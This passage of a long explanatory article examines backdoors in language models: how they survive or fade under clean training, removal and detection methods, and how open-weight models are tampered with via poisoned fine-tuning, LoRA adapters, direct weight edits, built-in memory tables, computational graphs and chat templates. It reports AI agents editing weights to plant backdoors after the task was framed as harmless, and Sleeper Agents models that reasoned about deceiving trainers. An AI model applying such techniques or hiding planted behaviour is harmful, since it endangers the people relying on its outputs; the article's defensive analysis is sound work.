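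Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. That is plausible, but those models are orders of magnitude larger than any in these pretraining experiments. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how well a backdoor of this kind would survive that stage.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

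Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. A backdoor causes errors only when the trigger is present, so if none of the examples contains the trigger, there are no backdoor-related errors for training to correct.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose a model's output is

f(x) + t(x) · b,

where f(x) is its normal answer to the input x, t(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the planted behaviour. On a clean example t(x) is 0, so b has no effect on the output. Changing b can't reduce the error, and training leaves it alone however many clean examples there are.

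In real models, a backdoor shares weights with the model's other behavior, so training on clean examples can damage it by accident. This is why some backdoors fade while others last, and why it is hard to predict which will last. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) lists persistence through fine-tuning as one of four key properties of backdoor attacks.

Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that made a model switch to German faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. Three versions that had all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different rates. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, about 100,000 clean examples reduced another backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

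Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model similar training brought it almost to zero. But the researchers could choose these examples because they knew what the planted behaviour was, and a firm that has no idea what its model might do wrong can't do the same.

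Hu and colleagues found that clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. That stage taught the model the conversation format used in the test requests, so it could then follow the requests and apply what it had learned from the poisoned data. The later stages had almost no effect.

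### *Sleeper Agents* and its replication

Much of the concern about lasting backdoors comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers deliberately trained backdoors into Claude models. When the trigger was present, one model repeated a hostile sentence and another wrote insecure code. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, which included examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

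The backdoors could survive all of these methods. According to *Sleeper Agents*, they lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the developers' test inputs but still responded to the real trigger, so it looked safer than it was.

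A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, suggests that durable backdoors are harder to create than the original study implied. The researchers installed the hostile-sentence backdoor in five versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. At first, all five responded to the trigger every time. Fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model but failed to remove it from the other four.

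Next they trained the models on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. This worked on four of the five models, although not quite completely on one of them. The researchers think the new style carried over to inputs with the trigger and displaced the hostile sentence. But the backdoor returned when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

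The fifth model, one of the smaller ones, kept its backdoor through both kinds of training. Its creators had taught it the behaviour without deceptive reasoning. Based on *Sleeper Agents*, they would have expected this to make the backdoor weaker. Small differences in the procedure, such as the choice of algorithm for adjusting the weights, also affected the results. Three backdoored models made by other people, however, lost their backdoors through ordinary fine-tuning.

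In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and came back as the same training continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. Someone using fine-tuning as a safeguard could therefore test the model while the backdoor was absent and wrongly conclude that it had been removed. The researchers' tests also relied on knowing the trigger, which a victim would not know.

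### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

Several methods published in 2026 try to remove backdoors more directly. Some work well in experiments, but the methods differ in how much the defender must know or control.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights without any further training. As a model processes text, it represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers, called activations. The method rests on the finding that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction, meaning a particular pattern across these numbers. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, and W is a table of weights that produces activations, the basic way to remove it is

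W′ = W − vvᵀW.

The new weights W′ can no longer add anything to the activations along v. But v, the backdoor's direction, partly overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it completely makes the model less safe. NEEDLE keeps the part involved in refusals. In tests on two model families and six attacks, it left the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared. But the researchers recommend it for cases where information about the trigger is available.

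Success also depended on knowing the trigger in a test of activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights. In the simplest form, the user adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, so that h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download modified open-weight models from strangers and can't tell what else has changed.

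The researchers first took a direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but they point out that users would not know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A firm that used steering as a precaution would need to check the kind of output it relies on.

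### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

A defender who controls the training has more options. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes defensive poisoning, in which the defender adds its own triggers to the training data. This is meant to make the model treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers alike, so that the defender can disable them together. Poisoning 1% of the data in this way reduced the attack's success rate to near zero for several types of trigger, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger.

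*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on security research, describes another method that works during training. The developer adds several small blocks to the model, steers any backdoor into one of them, and switches that block off before using the model. In most tests, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on records it doesn't fully trust could use either method, but neither was designed for a firm that downloads a model with a backdoor already in it.

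Such a firm needs a method that works on the finished weights. Antipov describes one for models fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers look for directions in the weights LoRA added that carry the backdoor's influence and remove them without retraining. This reduced the backdoor's success rates from nearly 100% to less than 10%.

Other methods rely on the possibility that different backdoors use some of the same components of a model. In one that Antipov reports, the defender makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different backdoor in each. The defender then looks for components that change in every copy, suppresses them in the suspect model, and briefly fine-tunes it to restore its normal performance. The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger or a clean copy of the model.

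*BackFlush* (2026) reports a simpler method, in which teaching a model additional material and then making it unlearn that material also removes older backdoors. It presents the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and no clean model for comparison. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) compares the internal changes that occur when a model unlearns different backdoors. If the changes are similar, unlearning a known backdoor may help to remove an unknown one. An attacker could respond by designing a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the usual kinds, and success against standard test backdoors would be weak evidence that a method could remove it.

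A defender can also wait for the trigger to appear. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The defender monitors incoming text for inputs that contain a trigger, locates the trigger and uses this information to remove the backdoor. This requires access to the weights and the inputs, but no prior knowledge of the attack. In the heart trial, the first affected notes would already have reached the model by then, so the firm would have to process the earlier notes again.

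A backdoor may remain even when a removal method seems to work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making models unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. They did not test backdoor removal, but the pirate experiment found the same problem with it.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because it means only that the planted behaviour has stopped, and the model may still give other wrong answers. If the model in the heart trial stopped recording heart failure as another illness but began marking the same notes as "unclear", the attack would count as defeated. The trial would still miss heart failure admissions, mostly from patients on the new drug.

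Researchers can measure how well these methods work because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. The firm in the heart trial could apply *BackFlush* to its downloaded model, but without knowing that the side effect was the trigger, it could not directly check whether the backdoor was gone.

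## How finished open-weight models are altered and passed on

The firm in the heart trial may never have dealt with the company that trained its model. Thousands of people publish modified versions of popular open-weight models, and a firm with a narrow task and a small budget will often choose one of these over the original. Everyone who modified the model before the firm got it had a chance to plant a backdoor in it.

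### From the developer to the user's server

Suppose the firm wants a model that reads clinical notes well and runs on a single server. A large company trains the original and uploads its weights to a hub, a website where anyone can publish models. The largest is Hugging Face. Someone else downloads the model, fine-tunes it on medical text and uploads the derivative. Another user compresses the derivative by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. The firm downloads this compressed copy.

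The developer's employees can change the model before its release, and anyone who takes over the developer's account on the hub can replace it afterwards. The person who fine-tunes it can change any weight without arousing suspicion, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights. Compression also alters nearly every number in the file. Some firms pay an outside service to fine-tune the model, and the security company Synacktiv lists these services among the ways an attacker could spread a poisoned model. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an insider or intruder could still edit the model after the download, on the server where it runs.

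Many derivatives are very small files, because someone who fine-tunes a model with LoRA can publish only the addition to the weights, called an adapter. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, calls adapters the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned language models. A firm could download the original model from its developer, confirm that nobody had changed it, and still introduce a backdoor by loading someone else's adapter.

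### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

The simplest way to alter a model is to fine-tune it with the same tools people use for legitimate customisation. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, did this to an open-weight model in July 2026. It took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

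Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when she told it to return to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Antipov reports that the model also produced the flaw in response to new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

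Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they had to hide their poisoned examples in a much larger clean dataset, and they wanted the behaviour to appear only after a trigger. Someone who controls the whole fine-tuning run does not have to hide the examples. Antipov's report gives no attack success rate and mentions no trigger, so Paxton-Fear's experiment is better evidence that altering a model is easy than that the alteration would stay hidden.

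Adding a backdoor with a trigger also takes little data and computing time. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes training a model to act as if its operator had given it an extra, secret instruction. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. When used to detect fraudulent emails, the model confidently rated every message from one chosen web domain as safe, however malicious. The model in the heart trial has the same kind of fault.

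The method does not depend on a particular model design. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used an adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. The models wrote malicious code only when working on certain software projects and otherwise behaved normally.

Lelle backdoored a small security model built to detect prompt injection. A small fraction of poisoned examples was enough, and the model remained as accurate as before on clean inputs. The poisoned examples used a reference to one numbered internet standard as the trigger, but a reference to any of these standards set off the backdoor. If medical terms work the same way, an attacker who used one side effect as the trigger might also affect notes that mention related ones. This would do more damage, but it would also give testers a better chance of finding the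 backdoor.

In one demonstration, David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data while it worked on drug-development tasks. Antipov reports that the model sent the data out through an email tool without notifying the user. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a pharmaceutical researcher adds an adapter to a reputable model so that it can process the laboratory's vocabulary. The adapter is a 35-megabyte file made with one graphics processor and 270 training examples. Nobody examines it, because the base model has already passed its tests.

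Attackers can target people who train models as well as people who use them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, describes how poisoned post-training datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. An agent that writes and runs analysis programs on trial data could do more harm than a model that only labels notes, because it could also change files.

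### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also change selected weights without training the model. Until recently this took considerable expertise, but Dabholkar and colleagues gave the work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two of Anthropic's models. The agents had to backdoor open-weight models that take both images and text. Three of the target models check images for unsafe content, and two answer questions about documents.

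The researchers did not let the agents train the models or go online. For the image-checking models, each agent had 50 images to experiment with, and a separate server scored its edits on another 50. The agent also had to design the trigger, a faint pattern that shifts each pixel by at most four levels of brightness, which is too little for a person to see. The table shows the runs with Opus 5.5 and gives success rates as ranges across three sets of test images.

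| Target model | Task | Share of weights changed | Cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Checking images | 0.003% | $23 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard | Checking images | 0.019% | $15 | 98–100% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Checking images | 0.015% | $10 | 98–100% |
| PaliGemma | Reading documents | 0.014% | $10 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading documents | 0.003% | $21 | 78–100% |

On clean images, the edited models scored within two percentage points of the originals. The agents did this mainly by repurposing neurons (small units of calculation inside the model) that hardly responded to ordinary images. All the completed runs on the image-checking models took less than two and a half hours. The researchers had described the job to the agents as harmless weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, by Mythos 5.2 on LlavaGuard.

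The two agents edited different parts of ShieldGemma 2. Opus 5.5 edited the final layer to push the answer towards "safe". Mythos 5.2 edited the part that processes images, so that the rest of the model processed a picture with the trigger as if it were a blank grey one. A defender could therefore know exactly what the backdoor did and still not know which weights to check.

The 78% success rate was for Qwen2-VL on scanned receipts. The attack often failed on long, narrow receipts but always worked when the image was less than 1.5 times as tall as it was wide, which would include an A4 page. The success rate understates the damage, because even when the attack failed, the model never gave the correct answer, only a garbled version of the attacker's text.

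A model altered to misread documents would be a serious problem in a trial, where staff may scan laboratory reports and old hospital records. But this trigger is much harder for an attacker to use than the side effect in the heart trial, because someone has to add the pattern to each image. A person at a hospital or at the firm that handles the scans could add it, but a stranger who uploaded the model could not.

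Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether compression removes the backdoors. The ShieldGemma 2 backdoor that Opus 5.5 had made still worked every time after compression to 8 or 4 bits. PaliGemma's backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but the model then matched an unedited one on only 39% of clean inputs. Several other edited models lost the backdoor and became useless, although unedited versions still worked after the same compression. The researchers conclude that compression either leaves the backdoor in place or ruins the model, but in one of their own results, 8-bit compression cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% and the model still matched the unedited one on 89% of clean inputs.

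A model that breaks when a user compresses it should arouse suspicion. An attacker can avoid this warning sign by trying several edits and uploading a compressed copy of the model with one that survived compression.

Language models can be edited in the same way. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made an agent run an attacker's command whenever a certain piece of text, which could be as ordinary as a date, appeared in the material it was working with. They used 23 recorded sessions to change seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. The command appeared in 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger text and in none of those without it. Claude Code, an AI agent, had discovered the main idea on its own in February 2026.

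Zeng and colleagues describe larger models as equally vulnerable, but their results are less uniform. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the success rate was 51% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. Zeng's and Dabholkar's teams both found that AI agents can detect most such edits by inspecting the weights.

### Tampering with a built-in memory

Some recent open-weight models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that is separate from the main body of the model. Short sequences of tokens in the text determine which entries the model looks up. It then adds the retrieved values to its activations, in roughly this way:

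h′ = h + α · We

Here h stands for the activations, e for the retrieved entry, and W for the weights that convert the entry into a usable form. The gate α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the entry the model adds, and depends on both the entry and the surrounding text. This design suits an attacker because the same phrase always retrieves the same entries, so the model already has a mechanism that can detect a trigger.

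In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, to make it comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. They left the table and the main body unchanged and retrained only the weights that convert the table's entries and control the gate, which make up 0.019% of the model.

The researchers trained one version of the model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. With the trigger, the attack worked on 47.8% of the 115 test requests in one set and 64.0% of the 50 in the other. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and zero. One of the altered models answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

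To confirm that the memory carried the backdoor, Fogel and colleagues built a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters that chose between five options. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, but only 0.32% of the time when they closed the gates over the trigger, even though the rest of the model could still read it. Choosing between options resembles classifying a discharge note more than answering a harmful request does, but the task was artificial and the model was thousands of times smaller than those in practical use.

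Anyone who checks a model piece by piece could miss the attack. A developer may distribute the memory table separately because it can be kept in cheaper storage. A user who verified only the main body would miss any tampering with the table. A user who verified both would still miss the change to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is in the weights between them.

### Code, calculation steps and chat templates

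A downloaded model can include code as well as weights. Files in an older format, based on a Python feature called pickle, can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens them. Many models also come with their own code, which users have to run because standard software does not support the model's design. An attacker can add ordinary malware to either, and that malware may steal patient records without affecting the model's answers.

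Other formats store the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, called the computational graph. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added steps to this graph that look for a trigger phrase, and disguised them as normal steps. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and it succeeded on more than 60% of malicious requests when the trigger was present. The attack needs very little change to the weights, so someone who checks only the weights could easily miss it.

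The chat template is an even easier target. It is a short program that combines the operator's instructions, the user's message and the earlier conversation into a single text input for the model. An attacker can edit the template to insert an extra instruction when a message contains the trigger. The effect resembles that of prompt injection, but the instruction comes with the model rather than in a document.

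This attack requires no training and no access to the training data. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests on eighteen models from seven families, using four programs for running models. Pillar Security calls templates a blind spot in current defences. In the GGUF format, which is popular for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights, so whoever makes the compressed copy can change both. But a template is readable text, so the firm in the heart trial could compare its template with the developer's in a few minutes, which is far easier than finding a backdoor in billions of weights.

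### What has happened on public hubs

Most of the known malicious uploads contain harmful code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security company JFrog found 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, or about 0.04% at most. The count does not show how many people loaded these models, or how many of the models were security researchers' own tests.

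Attackers can also upload altered models to a hub under names that resemble a trusted publisher's. In a 2023 demonstration known as PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI so that it misnamed the first person on the Moon. The model otherwise behaved almost exactly like the original. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name that left out one letter of the group's name. Researchers have since used similar edits to change the medical facts that models give.

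An attacker may be able to use a model's original address instead of a misspelled one. In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that when someone deleted an account on Hugging Face, a stranger could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that still fetched the model from that address would then get the stranger's version. The method resembles Carlini and colleagues' purchase of expired domains, except that the victim receives a finished model instead of a picture.

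Some backdoored models are shared openly on the hub. One example is lindafei001's *badnet-refusal-poisoned*, a small version of Llama 3.2 that refuses every request containing its trigger. Its page labels it as backdoored because it serves as a starting point for research on removing backdoors. The weights themselves contain no warning, so if someone merged this model into another without mentioning it, users of the new model would have no way of knowing.

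Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model carries a deliberate backdoor in its weights. This is only modest reassurance, because the search for such backdoors is much newer than the search for harmful code in files, which security companies have long known how to find and have looked for on a large scale. Microsoft released its scanner for backdoors in weights only in February 2026.

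### Government tests of Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some Western officials suspect that these models may serve the Chinese state. In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. When the testers used a common technique to bypass safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

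The centre presented these results as security risks. Eric Hartford, who fine-tunes and publishes open-weight models, called the report political and objected that it contained no evidence of a backdoor. He is right that weak resistance to malicious instructions is different from a backdoor. Ordinary testing reveals this weakness, whereas a backdoor is meant to pass such testing, and the weakness may only mean that a company put less effort into safety training. Whatever the cause, a model that obeys instructions hidden in documents is a poor choice for reading discharge notes.

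In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a finding that looks more like a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but about 27% of the time when CrowdStrike told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Tibet is a politically sensitive topic in China, and a topic can serve as a backdoor's trigger.

CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political speech, and that this might have accidentally worsened its code on sensitive topics. The effect is also weak for a deliberate backdoor, since most of the code had no serious flaws even when the sensitive topic was included. Tests of a model's outputs cannot show whether the effect was deliberate. Either way, a detail unrelated to a task can change how well a model performs it, and a drug company's testers will find this only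 if they think to vary that detail.

### File formats, hashes and signatures

Safer file formats are the best protection against malicious code. Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, holds only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening the file cannot run a program. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, since altered weights are also numbers. It also does not help if the user has to run separate code that comes with the model.

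Hashes work for models as they do for pictures, but only if the hash is published somewhere the attacker cannot edit. Someone who has taken over the developer's page on a hub can replace both the model and its hash.

A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the training was clean, because a developer could unknowingly train on poisoned web pages and then sign the poisoned model. The user also needs to know whose key to expect, because an impostor with a similar account name can sign files with their own key.

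Fogel and colleagues tried this approach against their own attack. They wrote a program that checks a model's files against a signed list before loading them. The program accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the altered version. They point out that it would also accept a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

Signatures are least useful for derivatives, the kind of model the firm in the heart trial downloaded. Fine-tuning and compression change the file, so the original developer's signature no longer matches it. Whoever made the derivative can sign it and state which model they started from, but the signature does not prove that the statement is true or complete.

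Instead of relying on a stranger's compressed copy, the firm can download the original and compress it itself, which takes little time or skill. Checking someone else's fine-tuning is much harder. To repeat it, the firm would need the training data and every setting, and even then small differences in hardware can produce slightly different weights. The firm would be safer fine-tuning the original on its own data, if it can trust those data.

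A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. For a model, it could name the base model, the datasets, any adapters and the software. Trend Micro considers such lists poorly suited to detecting backdoors, because they do not describe how the model behaves. They are more useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular adapter, a company with good records could quickly find out whether it had used that adapter, and in which trials.

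All these checks also need repeating. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for protecting a model's integrity from development through deployment. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like program code, by auditing them before use and watching for later changes. A firm that checked its model only when it downloaded it would not notice if an employee edited it a month later. Checking the hash each time the model loads would catch the edit, unless the employee could also change the stored hash.

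### Closed models

A closed model stays on its developer's computers. It is not distributed through a hub, strangers cannot release modified versions, and impostors have no file to imitate, so far fewer people have the chance to tamper with it. But users cannot inspect the weights, check a hash or run a scanner, so they have to trust the developer's security. The developer can also replace or adjust the model, and users cannot confirm what has changed.

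Poisoning during training affects both open-weight and closed models, since developers of both collect text from the web. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can also introduce a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* argues that neither open nor closed models come with a guarantee of how they will behave, because even open weights can't be read like program code. Antipov makes a similar point about commercial systems, whose developers receive customers' sensitive data but disclose very little about how the models process it.

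Open weights have one advantage for clinical research. A firm can keep an exact copy of the model it used and run it again on the same notes years later, if a better scanner appears or someone questions the result. With a closed model, it can do this only if the developer has kept the old version and will provide it.

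## Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor, and what scanners find

The firm in the heart trial tested its model on 400 notes from an older trial. The test fairly measured how the model handles similar notes, but the staff learned almost nothing about how it handles notes that mention the side effect.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some population of inputs, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. The chance that the model passes on all of them is

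(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a tester sees no failures in n inputs, the failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, the value at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. Statisticians call this the upper limit at 95% confidence. It is about 0.03% after 10,000 inputs without a failure, and about 0.75% after 400.

Both limits hold only for the population that supplied the test inputs. Suppose one note in 1,000 from the older trial mentioned the side effect. A random sample of 400 notes would have a 67% chance of containing no such note, so a model that got every such note wrong could still pass. If one note in 20 mentions the side effect in the new trial, 400 notes from that trial would include about 20. The source of the sample therefore matters more here than its size. Poisoned medical models have passed standard medical benchmarks for the same reason.

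A tester could instead try to find the trigger by brute force. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token sequences, and trying each one once at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Even then, the tester might miss the backdoor, because some of those that Hu and colleagues planted worked on only a fraction of attempts. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is hard because a discharge note with the wrong diagnosis looks like any other mistake.

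### Microsoft's scanner

The search becomes manageable if a scanner can extract a list of likely triggers from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, describes a way to do this. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

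The scanner first extracts text the model has memorised. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often produces something close to one of its training examples, sometimes a complete poisoned example with the trigger in it. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each next token, because different settings produce different text.

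Next it looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, groups the outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes its candidates from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The second is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, which falls when the trigger forces one particular response.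 The third is divergence, meaning how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner combines the three into a score for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a lower score is more suspicious. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

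Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger was present, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code, and it detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as before. A rate that high would matter a great deal to anyone scanning thousands of models on a hub.

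The scanner also did better than two earlier detection methods on the same models. One of these, ICLScan, found a third of the 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, even with a description of the planted behaviour. The new scanner found all 12 without that description.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model to ignore inexact triggers.

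### Where the scanner would struggle in the heart trial

The trigger in the heart trial is a topic. Doctors can describe the same side effect in many ways, so the poisoned examples may have no fixed string in common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a similar backdoor, which responded to users who were obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The researchers used one decoding setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so they tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner. Their result still suggests that the scanner may struggle with topic triggers.

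The scanner can find candidates without information about what the backdoor does, but it can't confirm one in the final step until someone decides what counts as misbehaviour. For the hostile-sentence models, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers to different prompts became. For the insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. A model that only answers "yes" or "no" gives similar answers anyway, so the firm would need its own measure, such as the share of known heart failure notes that the model gets wrong.

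The method also assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned text during fine-tuning. When an attacker edits the weights directly, as AI agents did in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments, there may be no poisoned text for the model to memorise.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted to mark a model as its own. Nobody has yet tried it on models that process images. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

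### ToxScreen and the search for bad behaviour

A tester may know what harm to look for without knowing the trigger. The firm in the heart trial could reasonably fear that its model records heart failure as something else. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked how much this knowledge helps a tester who also has the weights but has no training data, no clean version of the model and no certainty that a backdoor exists.

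They built about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some stopped refusing harmful requests, and others took a hostile tone, either in general or about one named person. The models closest to the heart trial were meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, and labelled harmful ones "safe" when the trigger appeared. The strongest backdoor of this kind had an attack success rate between 70% and 100% in five of the six base models, but only 15% in the sixth.

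Hughes and colleagues first tried to find the triggers with gradients. A gradient indicates which small changes to an input would most increase the probability of a chosen output. A search program uses it to replace tokens one by one until the model misbehaves. They tried three versions of this search, and none recovered a planted trigger. The programs found strings that made models misbehave, but these were generic jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

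A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The method generally did well where the backdoor worked well.

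The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so this result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that a tester would have thought to try it. This matters little for a one-token trigger, because a tester can try the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 150 prompts for each, that takes 7.5 million runs, which is a lot of computation but possible. For a three-token trigger, the complete list would have 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, which is too many to test.

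The firm in the heart trial could improve on a random list by inserting the name of each known side effect into notes on clear cases of heart failure and checking whether the diagnosis changed. A doctor would have to review the results, because a new symptom can legitimately make another diagnosis more likely. This test would catch the backdoor only if the attacker had chosen a side effect as the trigger.

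A high rank does not prove that a string is a trigger. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another version, 344 candidates scored higher than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself. A careful firm would reject such a model whatever the cause.

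To separate triggers from generic jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly small changes in the input alter the way a behaviour, such as refusing, depends on the model's weights. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without the candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A real trigger bypasses the normal mechanism for the behaviour, so the ratio falls. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The filter only narrows an existing list, so it can't find a trigger that the tester left out.

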